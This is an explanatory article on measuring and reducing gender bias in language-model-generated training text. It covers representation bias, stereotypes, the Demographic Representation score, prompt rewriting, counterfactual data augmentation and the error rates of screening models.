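# Removing gender bias from training text written by language models: prompt rewriting, model screening and the bias that remains

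## What is gender bias in training text written by a language model?

A language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text, which enables it to write. Synthetic training text is text written by a language model and used to train another model or to train the same one further. Such text has a gender bias when it treats women and men systematically differently. It may mention one gender more often than it should, tie certain jobs or traits to one gender, or describe women and men in different terms when the request didn't call for a difference. Developers worry about this because a model learns the biases in its training text, and the people who later use the model can rarely inspect that text.

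### From prompt to trained model

Developers generate training text with language models mainly because good human writing is scarce and takes work to collect and filter. The practice is most common in post-training, when developers take a model already trained on web text and train it further for particular tasks. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model for one culture whose developers drew more than half of its post-training data from a language model. The generated text may come from a stronger model than the one being trained, or from that model itself.

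A developer starts with a prompt, usually a template with slots for names, jobs or settings. A language model, called the generator, answers the prompt many times. A filter removes broken output such as refusals, empty answers and texts of the wrong length. The developer then trains a model, called the trained model, on what is left, often mixed with human writing. The prompts can be elaborate. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) describes a test set, rather than a training set, generated in the same way. Each prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o contained a definition of the sentence wanted, three good examples, three bad ones and a list of rules, and the model wrote at least ten samples for every pair of occupations.

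A model that generates training text gets much of its gender bias from the web text it learned from. In *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) searched a sample of 200 million tokens (words and pieces of words) from OpenWebText2, a large collection of web pages. They found "spokesman" 44,004 times and "spokeswoman" 14,044 times, and "businessman" 3,830 times and "businesswoman" 231 times. A generator trained on such pages tends to write like them, and the next model learns from what it writes. Li and colleagues call this bias inheritance. They study it by varying the share of generated text in the training set from none to half and observing how the trained model's behaviour changes.

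The common remedy has two steps. In the first, prompt rewriting, the developer changes the gendered terms in the generation prompts and has the generator write the text again. For example, a template that was always used for stories about a businessman is now used equally often for stories about a businesswoman. Then a second model, the screening model, checks each new text and discards those that still look biased. An older technique, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), swaps gendered words in the finished text, such as "he" for "she", instead of generating it again. Residual bias is the gender bias that remains in the dataset after rewriting and screening.

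### Three kinds of bias

Representation bias means that one gender appears more often than it should according to a chosen reference. Suppose a developer asks a model for 1,000 short biographies of surgeons without mentioning gender, and 900 are about men. Compared with an even split, the set has representation bias, even if every biography is accurate, kind and well written.

A stereotype is a text that ties a trait, role or behaviour to a gender. An invented example is "Like most girls, Ana soon gave up on the physics problem and went to help with dinner." This sentence would be a stereotype no matter how many other girls in the dataset solved the problem.

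A portrayal gap is a difference in how texts describe women and men when the prompts are otherwise the same. Suppose a generator, asked for a reference letter for Daniel, writes that he "steered the team through a hard year". Asked for the same letter for Daniela, it writes that she "was a warm presence in a hard year". Neither letter is unfriendly, so a reader might notice the gap only by comparing them.

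A dataset can have any of these without the others. For example, a set of a thousand surgeon biographies, half of them about women, is still biased if the women spend theirs worrying about childcare. *GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025), a suite of tests for gender bias, therefore scores the gender balance of invented characters separately from how well those characters fit stereotypes. The 12 models it tested wrote a disproportionate number of female characters in creative tasks, but they also gave the male characters mostly stereotypically male roles and traits, which a count of women alone would have missed.

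### What a single text cannot show

If 95 of 100 stories about engineers are about men, there is a pattern, even though each story is harmless on its own. Chance does not explain it, because a generator that was equally likely to write about a woman or a man would produce 95 or more stories about men in a set of 100 less than once in 10²² tries.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) distinguishes instance harm, which a single output causes by itself, from distributional harm, which appears only across many outputs. A slur is an instance harm. The sentence "He was a doctor" is not, but a model may cause distributional harm if it makes doctors male more often than any other gender when the context leaves their gender open. A screening model that reads a dataset one text at a time can therefore catch the slur, but it can't detect that doctors are male more often across the dataset.

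In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) divide the biases of training data in the same way. An explicit stereotype appears in a particular sentence, as with Ana. An implicit stereotype is an association that no single sentence states and that is visible only across the whole dataset, for instance when nearly all the nurses are "she" and nearly all the engineers are "he". Li and colleagues use the terms somewhat differently. They call openly stated bias explicit and subtle bias implicit, so implicit bias can occur within one text, where a name alone may hint at gender and culture. The definitions from Görge and colleagues are more useful for cleaning data, because a developer can use them to decide whether to look at sentences or at counts.

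Language models can produce implicit gender stereotypes even when the prompt doesn't mention gender. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 texts from five 2023 models, all long superseded, using prompts that never specified gender or race. Half the prompts paired a character who had power with one who didn't, such as a doctor giving critical care to a patient. A single story with a male doctor and a female patient is plausible, but if the roles are repeatedly assigned that way, the dataset associates authority with men. Shieh and colleagues count such subordination as a separate harm from omission, where a group hardly appears at all.

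Portrayal gaps also usually appear only across many texts. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories from 12 kinds of narrator in families from 35 countries, and within each combination changed only whether the listening child was a daughter or a son. In the 62,873 usable stories, they counted words of agency (acting and achieving) and communion (warmth and closeness). Stories for daughters had 32.14 agency words and 49.33 communion words per 1,000 tokens, while stories for sons had 34.88 and 46.00. After adjustment for model, country and narrator, stories for sons had 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words. The gap was larger for highly assertive words, which were 18.9% more frequent in stories for sons.

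A parent reading a bedtime story would be unlikely to notice this difference, because more than 98% of the stories for either child contained both sorts of word and only the proportion changed. The difference is also not quite the same as the one between the two reference letters, because the prompts specified the listener's gender, while the counts covered every character in the story. Word counts are only a proxy for what readers notice. Three people who compared 50 matched pairs of stories agreed with one another consistently, but how well their judgements matched the word counts varied across dimensions.

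### The Demographic Representation score

Representation bias is the easiest of the three to put a number on. The Demographic Representation (DR) score measures how far the shares of gendered words lie from an even split. It comes from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad programme of tests for language models, which applied it to what models wrote. Görge and colleagues apply it to training data. They draw up a list of words for each group ("she", "mother" and "actress" for women, "he", "father" and "actor" for men), count how often each list occurs, and compute

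DR = ½ × Σ | cᵢ / C − 1/M |

M is the number of groups, cᵢ is the count for group i, C is the total count, and the sum runs over the groups. The term 1/M is the share each group would have if the counts were equal.

Their corpus, the Small Heap, has 235,461 female and 592,243 male terms, 827,704 in all. The female share is therefore 0.28447 and the male share 0.71553. Each lies 0.21553 from one half, so

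DR = ½ × (0.21553 + 0.21553) ≈ 0.216

or about five male terms for every two female ones. With two groups the score is simply the distance of either share from 0.5. It is 0 for an even split and 0.5 for a dataset that mentions only one gender, and the hundred engineers, counted one per story, would score 0.45.

For M groups, the maximum score is (M − 1)/M. Görge and colleagues print it as 1/M, which is correct only for two groups. Their score for five religions is 0.41, which is above the maximum of 1/5 that their formula gives.

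The Small Heap is a 50-million-token corpus of human-written web text that Bartl and Leavy assembled from web pages (50%), news articles (30%) and English Wikipedia (20%). The score is calculated the same way for human-written and generated text, but the Small Heap's 0.216 describes the kind of material that generators learn from and can't be used to estimate the bias in what they write.

The score does not show the direction of the bias, so a dataset with too many women can score the same as one with too few, and a developer has to report the counts beside it. It also counts words rather than people, so one long story full of "he" affects it more than several short ones about women. For practical reasons, Görge and colleagues count only female and male terms, so the score leaves out people who are neither. The choice of words matters less than one might expect. They used 142 pairs, but on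 this corpus the score barely changed once the lists reached the 30 most frequent words. A simple word count also needs no correction for a model's mistakes, unlike a figure that depends on a model's judgement of each text.

Text with mostly neutral wording can still be biased in its few gendered words. Bartl and Leavy made a version of the Small Heap with neutral nouns and "they" in place of "he" and "she". It had fewer gendered words, but those that remained still leaned male, and Görge and colleagues gave it a score of 0.145. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) found a larger imbalance in *Neutrality Bites*, where six models finished 23,800 short stories about talking animals of unstated gender. In more than half, the models used "it", "they" or no pronoun for the animal. But 40.6% of the stories had a masculine animal and 2.2% a feminine one, so only about one in twenty of the gendered animals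 was female. Counted by story, the score is roughly 0.45, about the same as for the engineers.

### Biased compared with what?

A score of 0.45 is a problem only if the dataset should have been balanced by gender. The DR score is based on that assumption, which is one of several a developer could make.

Another standard is that text should match the real world. Görge and colleagues call a departure from the target population "population bias", and note that the DR formula measures it if the expected shares replace 1/M. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, compares a dataset with population figures in this way, and uses an even split for attributes, such as body type, that lack reliable statistics. For jobs, the usual source is labour statistics. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* uses US labour statistics to classify occupations as male or female.

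A third possibility is that gender is irrelevant to the task, as when a parent asks for a bedtime story without mentioning what the child likes. Muthukumarana and colleagues hold that swapping "daughter" for "son" in such a request should not systematically narrow the abilities, activities or roles in the story. This standard concerns how the text treats each gender, so balancing the number of male and female characters cannot satisfy it.

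A single occupation shows how much depends on the choice. *Strike a POSE* (2026), a study of image generators, uses 20 occupations in which women made up between 2.9% and 92.1% of workers in a 2023 US survey. Suppose a language model writes 100 texts about people in the occupation where women made up 2.9%.

| Texts about the occupation | Reference: even split | Reference: labour statistics (2.9% women) | Reference: gender is irrelevant |
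|---|---|---|---|
| 5 women, 95 men | 0.45, far too few women | 0.021, slightly too many women | Undecided until someone compares how the texts describe women and men |
| 50 women, 50 men | 0, unbiased | 0.471, far too many women | Undecided, for the same reason |

Five women is far too few if the standard is an even split, but slightly too many if the standard is the present workforce, which is 2.9% women. Both standards can be defended. A dataset meant to describe the present workforce would mislead if half of these workers were women. A dataset of stories or sample dialogues doesn't need to match the workforce, and if it copies the 2.9%, the model trained on it will learn to make the worker a man nearly every time. The generator acquired its own imbalance from web text in the same way. Most synthetic training text invents its people, so an even split seems the better standard for it, provided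 that someone also checks how the texts describe those people. That choice is a judgement about what the text is for, and no formula can settle it. Pikuliak acknowledges that any reading of bias reflects the reader's moral values, and he sets his own thresholds as an egalitarian.

No real-world statistics exist for some characters, such as talking bears, so Finkley and colleagues compared their models with people instead. Of 1,327 human answers to a nearly identical prompt, 13.4% made the animal feminine and 39.9% masculine. The models fell far short of even that ratio of females to males, but a model that matched it would still write about three males for every female.

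## How are generation prompts rewritten across gendered terms?

Prompt rewriting lets a developer request as many stories about women as about men. The developer replaces every word in a prompt that specifies someone's gender with a slot, fills the slot with female, male and neutral words in turn, and has the generator write new text for each version. The steps are simple, but English has irregular pairs, ambiguous pronouns and gendered names that can cause errors, and some prompts make no sense once the gender changes.

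### One prompt in five versions

Suppose a developer's collection of prompts contains this one:

> Write a 200-word story about Martin, a salesman who promises his daughter he'll be home for her birthday.

Six words in the prompt indicate gender: "Martin", "salesman", "his", "daughter", "he'll" and "her". A program can find "Martin" with a list of first names and the other five with a list of gendered words. But it can't tell from these lists that "her" refers to the daughter and the other pronouns to Martin, which matters if the developer changes only one person's gender.

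Changing only the parent gives "Martina, a saleswoman who promises her daughter she'll be home for her birthday", and now the birthday could be the mother's. The neutral version is worse. In "Robin, a salesperson who promises their child they'll be home for their birthday", the last two pronouns could refer to Robin, the child or both. The generator would get a clear request for fathers and a muddled one for everybody else. The easiest repair is to reword the prompt with fewer pronouns before turning it into a template:

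> Write a 200-word story about [NAME], a [JOB] who promises [PRONOUN] [CHILD] a birthday party and then has to work late.

| Parent | Child | What follows "Write a 200-word story about" |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Girl | Martin, a salesman who promises his daughter a birthday party and then has to work late |
| Man | Boy | Martin, a salesman who promises his son a birthday party and then has to work late |
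| Woman | Girl | Martina, a saleswoman who promises her daughter a birthday party and then has to work late |
| Woman | Boy | Martina, a saleswoman who promises her son a birthday party and then has to work late |
| Not stated | Not stated | Robin, a salesperson who promises their child a birthday party and then has to work late |

To get 1,000 stories, the developer can generate 200 from each row, which gives 400 about fathers, 400 about mothers and 200 about a parent whose gender the prompt doesn't specify. One name per gender is too few, because every woman selling things in the training text would be called Martina. Names also hint at age and culture, so the female and male names should be similar in both. Otherwise the two sets of stories will differ in more than gender.

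Prompts from the neutral row can still produce gendered stories, because a generator often supplies a gender that the prompt leaves out. The talking animals, for example, were far more often masculine than feminine. In *Fifty Shades of Bias*, Hada, Seth and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to complete the sentence "The country discovered new land", and the model added that the brave men who explored the land had claimed it for their king.

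A gendered word in the prompt can make the output more biased, though. Given "The male entered the office", the same model wrote that he did so confidently while "the female" hesitated at the door. Such outputs show that naming one gender can lead the model to compare it with the other. They don't show how often ordinary requests produce biased text, because Hada and colleagues had asked for biased text to get 1,000 statements with different degrees of bias. Twenty people then judged which statements were more biased. Every statement generated from a stereotyped starting sentence fell in the most biased of three groups, as did about a third of those whose starting sentence only mentioned a gender.

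The last step is to check that each story kept the gender specified in the prompt. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (Karri and Mallireddy, 2025) does this by looking for the right gendered words in each text, or by running a classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories) and accepting its answer if its confidence is at least 75%. Looking for words is too crude for the birthday story, because a story about Martina may contain more "he" than "she" if her husband runs the party. The check has to find the words that refer to her.

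The developer should regenerate failed stories rather than drop them. If 50 of the 400 stories about mothers fail and only 10 of the 400 about fathers do, dropping them leaves 350 about mothers and 390 about fathers, so the set is uneven again.

### Which words belong on the list

A program finds only the gendered words on its list. Görge and colleagues set six conditions for the words on theirs. A word must name a group or a member of one, be spelled correctly, and refer to only one gender. It must not rest on a stereotype, so "nurse" can't count as a female word. They also exclude compounds such as "male developer", which a program might count twice, and personal names, because some, like Jordan, fit either gender.

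To fill the lists, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for 300 words per gender, 15 times, and collected 1,154 different female words and 1,358 male ones. They removed words that never occur in the Small Heap and kept the most frequent, which left 324 pairs. A single person approved 142 of them. The rejected words included "manager", which GPT-4.1 had supplied as a male word, so a language model that helps draw up the lists can evidently introduce the bias they are meant to remove.

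These conditions suit counting words better than rewriting prompts. Omitting a rare word barely changes a count, but it can leave a rewritten prompt with a phrase like "Martina, a salesman". A developer who rewrites prompts must also include names, despite the rule against them, because "Martin" indicates the character's gender even when every other word is neutral.

Some pairs differ in more than gender. An older list that many researchers use has 222 pairs, and the 171 that passed the same inspection still include "governor" with "governess" and "bloke" with "wench", even though a governor runs a state and a governess teaches other people's children. The newer list has neither pair, but it isn't one-to-one. It matches "lady" with "gentleman", "gent", "lord" and "laird", so a program that replaces female words with male ones has to choose among them. Prompt rewriting also needs a neutral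 word for each pair. "Salesperson", "child" and "spouse" are easy, but English has no everyday neutral word for an aunt or uncle, so a prompt about an aunt has to use "relative".

### Swapping words in finished text

Counterfactual data augmentation edits the generated stories rather than the prompts. If a story contains the lines "Martin loosened his tie and rang his wife. 'Tell her I'm sorry,' he said," a program with paired word lists changes them to "Martin loosened her tie and rang her husband. 'Tell him I'm sorry,' she said." The result is grammatical, but the program has no names on its list, so the character is now a woman still called Martin. The swap also changes the person receiving the apology from female to male.

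CDA's great advantage is that it leaves the plot unchanged, so whatever the generator wrote for a man now happens to a woman. If the developer instead changes the prompt and generates the story again, Martina may have no tie and make no phone call. She may leave work early after all, or feel guilty throughout the story. The new text will probably read better, because the generator fits the name, the pronouns and the details to one another, but there is no guarantee that Martina's story will match Martin's. Regenerating can therefore correct a shortage of women in the text while introducing stereotypes about them.

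For invented characters, regenerating still seems better for getting the right numbers of women and men, because the stories read naturally and the developer can generate as many as needed. CDA is better for making sure that women and men do the same things. A developer could combine the two by generating half the stories from each version of the prompt and then swapping the gendered terms in all of them, though swapping introduces errors.

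CDA is older than the large-scale use of generated training text. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work on coreference resolution, the task of deciding whom a pronoun refers to. In 2018 Zhao and colleagues swapped the gendered words in training data for that task, and other researchers soon extended the idea to language technology in general. In 2019 Hall Maudslay and colleagues proposed replacing some sentences at random instead of adding a swapped copy of each, and Zmigrod and colleagues adapted the method to languages with richer grammatical endings than English.

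Those proposals differ in whether they keep the original sentence. In two-sided swapping, the developer keeps each sentence and adds its swapped copy. If 95 of 100 sentences about engineers have "he" and 5 have "she", the result is 200 sentences with 100 of each. Every trait and activity now occurs equally often with both pronouns, but the dataset has doubled and every sentence has a near-duplicate. In one-sided swapping, the swapped sentence replaces the original, so the dataset stays the same size.

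The developer then has to decide how many sentences to replace. In the plain version that Görge and colleagues distilled from earlier work, a program swaps each sentence about the larger group with a probability of one half. That gives an even split only if the other group was missing. With 70 "he" sentences and 30 "she" sentences, it leaves about 35 "he" sentences and 65 "she" sentences. To get an even split, the program should swap half the difference between the two counts, which here is 20.

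A list of word pairs isn't enough for swapping pronouns, because some pronouns have more than one counterpart. "Her" corresponds to "his" in "her tie" but to "him" in "tell her", while "his" becomes "her" before a noun and "hers" on its own. CDA programs therefore use a part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word with its grammatical role, to choose the right pronoun. Errors are easy to spot because they produce ungrammatical phrases such as "she told his".

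### The safeguards in the Fraunhofer pipeline

Görge and colleagues built a more careful version of CDA into a pipeline for cleaning text. It works on finished, human-written text, but a developer could apply most of its safeguards to generation prompts too.

After a screening model has removed strong stereotypes, the pipeline sets aside sentences that may be historical or political, because swapping gendered terms in them could make a true statement false. It skips any sentence that contains a number from 1000 to 2029, which might be a year, or a word from a list that includes "president", "vote", "war", "century" and "died". This filter is crude and would also skip "She read a 1200-page novel", which is neither historical nor political. The pipeline then calculates how many of the remaining sentences it must change for an even split, rather than deciding at random whether to change each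 one.

A language model chooses the new word in 80% of cases, picking whichever word on the list fits the sentence best. In the other 20%, the program picks a word at random, for variety. A language model then compares the old and new sentences and answers "valid" or "invalid". Its instructions include examples of both. "The female doctor examined the patient carefully" is a valid replacement for the same sentence with a male doctor, while "The man is pregnant" is an invalid replacement for "The lady is pregnant".

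To test whether these precautions help, one person judged what each method had done with 100 sentences. The pipeline made the right decision for 77% of them and plain swapping for 40%. The margins of error are about eight and ten percentage points, respectively, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Still, the figures rest on one person's judgement. A right decision could also mean leaving a sentence alone, so the 77% is not the share of the pipeline's swaps that were correct. The pipeline left many more sentences alone than plain swapping did, changing about 80,000 in the Small Heap compared with about 190,000.

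Gender was also the easiest case. For religion, the same comparison gave 46% and 6%. Görge and colleagues explain that writers often have to mention gender when it has nothing to do with their point, as in "The engineer said she would review the code", but seldom mention a person's religion unless it matters. Swapping "she" for "he" in that sentence doesn't change its point, so careful swapping could reduce the imbalance more for gender than for age or religion, though it did not remove it completely.

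### Writing text that is easy to swap

A developer who controls the prompts can avoid many of these errors by asking for sentences that still work after gendered terms are swapped. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* does this for SynthBias, its test set of sentences about pairs of occupations. The prompt template has one slot for an occupation with mostly male workers and one for an occupation with mostly female workers, both filled from a list of 40 occupations. The researchers left out pairs in which the shares of women differed by less than ten percentage points. The instructions require each sentence to mention both occupations once and contain exactly one pronoun, placed after both occupations.

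The pronoun has to be ambiguous in half the task and clearly refer to one of two people in the other half. In one ambiguous sentence, a baker and a janitor are on a coffee break together "and she told a funny story", where "she" could be either of them. After simple rules removed sentences that broke the format, 20,178 went to human raters who had passed a test. The raters judged whether each sentence was coherent and which occupation the pronoun could refer to. They found 508 sentences incoherent, and many more failed because the raters disagreed or the pronoun's reference did not match the prompt. The remaining 15,878 sentences were 7,066 ambiguous ones and 8,812 clear ones.

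The researchers then added a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped, which doubled the set to 31,756. This is two-sided CDA applied to sentences where very little can go wrong. The sentence about the baker's funny story, for example, has only one pronoun to change and mentions no names, spouses or beards. The raters saw only one version of each sentence, though, so the second half of the dataset depends on the program having chosen correctly between "his" and "him".

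One-pronoun sentences about bakers and janitors suit a test of pronouns, but they are so monotonous that a model would learn very little about writing from them.

### Rewriting the whole sentence

One option between swapping words and writing new text is to give a language model the finished sentence and ask for a version about the other gender. Karri and Mallireddy give GPT-4 the sentence and the target gender, with instructions to keep the meaning, change only names, pronouns and similar cues, avoid stereotypes and add no facts. GPT-4 writes two versions of each sentence. Programs then discard versions that have the wrong gender, have lost an essential word, contain toxic language or nearly duplicate another, and people read about one in twenty of the rest.

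Karri and Mallireddy illustrate the advantage of rewriting over plain swapping with three sentences. In the first, a plain swap turns "He mans the grill" into "She mans the grill", while a rewrite gives "She tends the grill", a small improvement. In the second, bridesmaids help a woman zip up her wedding dress. A plain swap has groomsmen helping a man into his wedding dress, while the rewrite has them helping him fasten his tie. The rewrite is plausible, but the model invented the tie even though the prompt forbids new facts.

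In the third example, an obstetrician tells a patient to avoid heavy lifting in the third trimester. Swapping the gendered terms makes the patient a man. The rewrite reads well because it keeps her a woman, so it would fail the method's own check for the requested gender. Three hand-picked examples are weak evidence for the method, but they show its central problem, which is that the more freedom a model has to make a sentence natural, the less certain the developer can be that only the gender changed.

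Parihar and colleagues deliberately give the model even more freedom. They worry that swapped sentences are too simple and unnatural, and that training on them makes a model worse at language. Their method, Context-CDA, first swaps the words and then has Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, rephrase the result with more context.

Because the text is meant for a smaller model, they then remove what that model finds hard to interpret. They collect several rephrasings of a sentence and group those that mean the same, that is, those that logically imply one another. The measure of uncertainty, semantic entropy, is

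SE ≈ −(1/|C|) × Σ log p(Cⱼ | x)

where x is the sentence, Cⱼ is a group of rephrasings with the same meaning, p is the probability of that group and |C| is the number of groups. If every rephrasing means the same thing, there is one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. With two equally likely meanings, it is about 0.69. They discard the sentences with the highest entropy, for instance the top 30%. This filter removes confusing text, but it takes no account of gender, so a perfectly clear stereotype passes.

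Another approach is to prompt for content that contradicts stereotypes rather than specify a gender. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Based Data Augmentation for Improved Parameter-Efficient Debiasing of LLMs*, had ChatGPT list terms for social groups and then write sentences linking those terms to counter-stereotypical traits. A dataset of 500 such sentences was enough for their purposes. One example is an appeal to love the Godfather "not for his power, but for his genuine kindness".

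In another version, Han and colleagues let ChatGPT choose the group, and it wrote that being a cheerleader doesn't mean that a girl "isn't the top student in her calculus class". This sentence only makes sense to someone who expects cheerleaders to be bad at mathematics, so it repeats the stereotype while denying it. A story about a cheerleader who is good at calculus, without the comment, would avoid this problem, and researchers can request one through ordinary prompt rewriting.

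### When a swap makes no sense

Pregnancy is the standard example. A checking model can reject "The man is pregnant", but that rule also excludes transgender men who become pregnant. Rejecting a prompt is seldom the best option. "Write a story about a pregnant teacher" has no ordinary male version, but the developer can change it to "Write a story about a teacher who is about to become a parent", which works for any gender. If the prompt is for a leaflet on the third trimester, the developer should leave it unchanged and use other prompts to balance the genders in the dataset.

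Real people are harder for CDA because a program can't easily tell who is real. One sentence in the Small Heap is about a billionaire investor who says "he" has enough backing for a ballot on splitting California into six states. The filter for political text missed it, and the careful pipeline in Görge and colleagues changed "he" to "she". The new sentence is grammatical and plausible, but false. A developer who works with prompts can instead address the imbalance by asking for biographies of as many real women as real men, without changing anyone's gender.

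Kinship and relationship words depend on each other, so changing one changes what the others mean. If "he" becomes "she" in a sentence about his wife, the marriage becomes one between two women. The new sentence is fine in itself, but it no longer tests the effect of changing only one thing. The pipeline's checking model would still accept it, since it is instructed to accept a sentence in which a woman hopes for a celebrity girlfriend where the original had a boyfriend.

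Some sentences depend on the relationship they describe. Another sentence in the Small Heap is about a teacher whom a Catholic school reportedly fired after she listed her female partner in her mother's obituary. If the teacher becomes a man, the reported reason for the firing disappears. Family terms also don't always refer to relatives. In a third sentence, a man addresses a friend as "brother", and the pipeline changed it to "sister".

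Changing a character's gender requires changing more words in languages with grammatical gender. Turning "a tired salesman" into "a tired saleswoman" changes only the noun, but turning the German "ein müder Verkäufer" into "eine müde Verkäuferin" also changes the article and the adjective. A program that swaps only the noun makes a mistake in nearly every sentence. Regenerating the story is clearly easier here, because the developer has to get the grammar right only in the prompt and the generator produces the rest. Neutral prompts remain difficult because "Verkäufer" can mean either a man or a seller of any gender.

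Most of these methods, including the Fraunhofer pipeline, also assume that there are two genders. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* told the generator to avoid "they" in sentences that were supposed to be ambiguous, because readers can't always tell whether it means one person or several. In a sentence about a baker and a janitor, "they" could mean either of them or both.

Story prompts can easily include non-binary parents, but neutral wording alone isn't enough. "Robin, a salesperson who promises their child a birthday party" leaves Robin's gender open, and the generator may well write Robin as a man. A developer who wants stories about non-binary parents has to ask for them explicitly, in a sixth row of the table, and then check the stories for "they" as well as "she" and "he".

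## How does a second model screen the new text, and what does it miss?

Even when prompt rewriting produces as many stories about Martina as about Martin, the generator may still write that Martina, like most mothers, would rather be at home. A second model screens for such stories by checking each new text against a written definition of bias, and the developer discards or regenerates the texts it flags. In published tests, screening models caught between a quarter and nearly all of the biased texts, but the model that caught the most also flagged about half of the unbiased ones.

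### From a definition to a verdict

A screening prompt has to define bias, because a model that only gets the question "Is this biased?" will apply some definition of its own. The pipeline from Görge and colleagues defines a stereotype as a belief about how the members of a social group probably behave or what they are like. The prompt then takes a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, through six questions about a sentence:

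1. Does it mention a social group?
2. Which words name the group?
3. Does it express a belief about the group rather than a fact?
4. What information does it give about the group?
5. Is that information about behaviour, features or traits?
6. Does the sentence contain a stereotype?

Only the last answer counts as the verdict. The earlier ones make the model work through the definition first. The prompt also contains solved examples, which label "It always rains in London" as not a stereotype, because it mentions no social group, and "Young women are usually too emotional to make a decision!" as a stereotype.

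These examples matter as much as the definition. One describes women who stay in science and have to fight harder than their male peers just to do their work, and the prompt gives the answer "yes". Many readers would call that a description of discrimination, not a stereotype about women. A developer who reused the prompt to screen fiction might lose stories in which a woman faces unfair treatment.

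A yes-or-no label also doesn't distinguish a faint hint of bias from a blatant insult. To separate them, Görge and colleagues pass the flagged sentences to a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which answers questions about each sentence's wording rather than judging its bias. The questions include whether the sentence is about one person or a whole group, whether the word for the group is insulting, and whether the behaviour is a single event ("the girl helped her mother yesterday") or a lasting trait ("this girl is helpful"). A formula fitted to human ratings of 142 sentences turns the answers into a score from 0 to 1. The pipeline deletes the sentences that score above a threshold.

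Stories need a slightly different procedure from web pages. Deleting one sentence can leave a gap in the plot, so the developer should discard the whole story and have the generator write another from the same prompt. The screening model should also read the story as a whole. The Fraunhofer pipeline examines only sentences that contain a word from its lists, so it can miss the stereotype in "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers", where the second sentence has no gendered word.

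### What a screen does to 10,000 stories

Recall is the share of biased texts that a screening model flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unbiased texts that it flags. Suppose a developer screens 10,000 rewritten stories, 1,200 of which contain a stereotype, with a model that has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

| | Flagged and discarded | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
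| Stereotyped stories | 840 | 360 | 1,200 |
| Other stories | 880 | 7,920 | 8,800 |
| All stories | 1,720 | 8,280 | 10,000 |

The screen cuts the share of stereotyped stories from 12% to 4.3%, but it misses 360 of them. More than half of the stories it discards are not stereotyped.

If the developer runs the same screen again to check the result, it flags none of the 8,280 stories. The model has already passed all of them, and with the randomness in its answers switched off, it classifies the same text the same way each time. The second run therefore provides no information about the 360. To estimate how many are left, the developer needs the model's error rates, which have to be measured on stories that people have labelled.

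Replacing the discarded stories doesn't lower the share of stereotyped stories either. The developer has to generate about 2,080 more stories to get back to 10,000, because the screen also rejects some of the replacements. The replacements that pass contain stereotypes as often as the stories that passed the first time, so the full set has about 435 stereotyped stories, still 4.3%.

When the screen produces a score, the developer can lower the threshold to catch more stereotypes, but this also produces more false positives. In this dataset, each extra percentage point of recall removes 12 more stereotyped stories, and each extra point on the false-positive rate removes 88 more good ones. A low threshold usually still makes more sense here because generated stories are easy to replace, provided that the mistaken flags don't fall mostly on stories about one gender. If the stories were scarce,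 the loss of good ones would be a strong argument for a high threshold.

### Small filters on real sentences

Görge and colleagues' detection step correctly classified 93.4% of the examples in StereoSet, a test set of short sentences constructed to be stereotypical or not, but only 68.7% of 134 real sentences from the Small Heap. Adding the scoring step raised accuracy on the Small Heap sentences to 79.9%. They compared their method with three existing filters: ALBERT-V2, a small stereotype classifier; Perspective API, which scores comments for hostility; and Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta.

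Accuracy is a poor guide to these results because most of the 134 sentences contain no stereotype. A filter that never flagged anything would have been about 78% accurate, which is higher than the detection step and nearly as high as the best result. The detection step's published "recall" of 75.1% can also mislead, because it averages the share of stereotyped sentences flagged with the share of other sentences passed. The table gives the counts that reproduce the published accuracy, recall and precision of all five filters. These counts imply 30 stereotyped sentences, although the dataset description lists 31.

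| Filter | Accuracy | Stereotyped sentences flagged, of 30 | Other sentences flagged, of 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection step alone | 68.7% | 26 | 38 |
| Detection and scoring | 79.9% | 18 | 15 |
| Perspective API | 67.2% | 24 | 38 |
| ALBERT-V2 | 58.2% | 23 | 49 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.7% | 8 | 20 |

The detection step had a recall, in the usual sense, of 87%, and the scoring step cut it to 60%. Accuracy rose only because the scoring step removed 23 false alarms while losing eight real stereotypes. A developer who can easily replace discarded stories might prefer to use the detection step alone, even though it is less accurate. Llama Guard 3 did worst overall, although ALBERT-V2 was less accurate. It flagged 27% of the stereotyped sentences and 19% of the others, so its flags were almost no help in telling them apart. This isn't surprising, because Meta built it to catch things like slurs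 and calls for discrimination, and many stereotypes are neither.

All these figures are rough. With only 30 stereotyped sentences, a measured recall of 60% is compatible with a true recall of about 42% to 75%. The sample is also harder to classify than ordinary text, because the models had disagreed about most of it. Stereotypes are rare in ordinary text, so Görge and colleagues ran four models over 10,000 random sentences and chose 140 by how many models had flagged them: 30 each for none, one, two and three, and 20 for all four. They then dropped six unclear sentences. Across the whole corpus, the detection step flagged only 6.6% of the sentences that mentioned a gender, an age group or a religion, so its false-positive rate there must be far below the 37% in the sample. Its recall on ordinary text is unknown.

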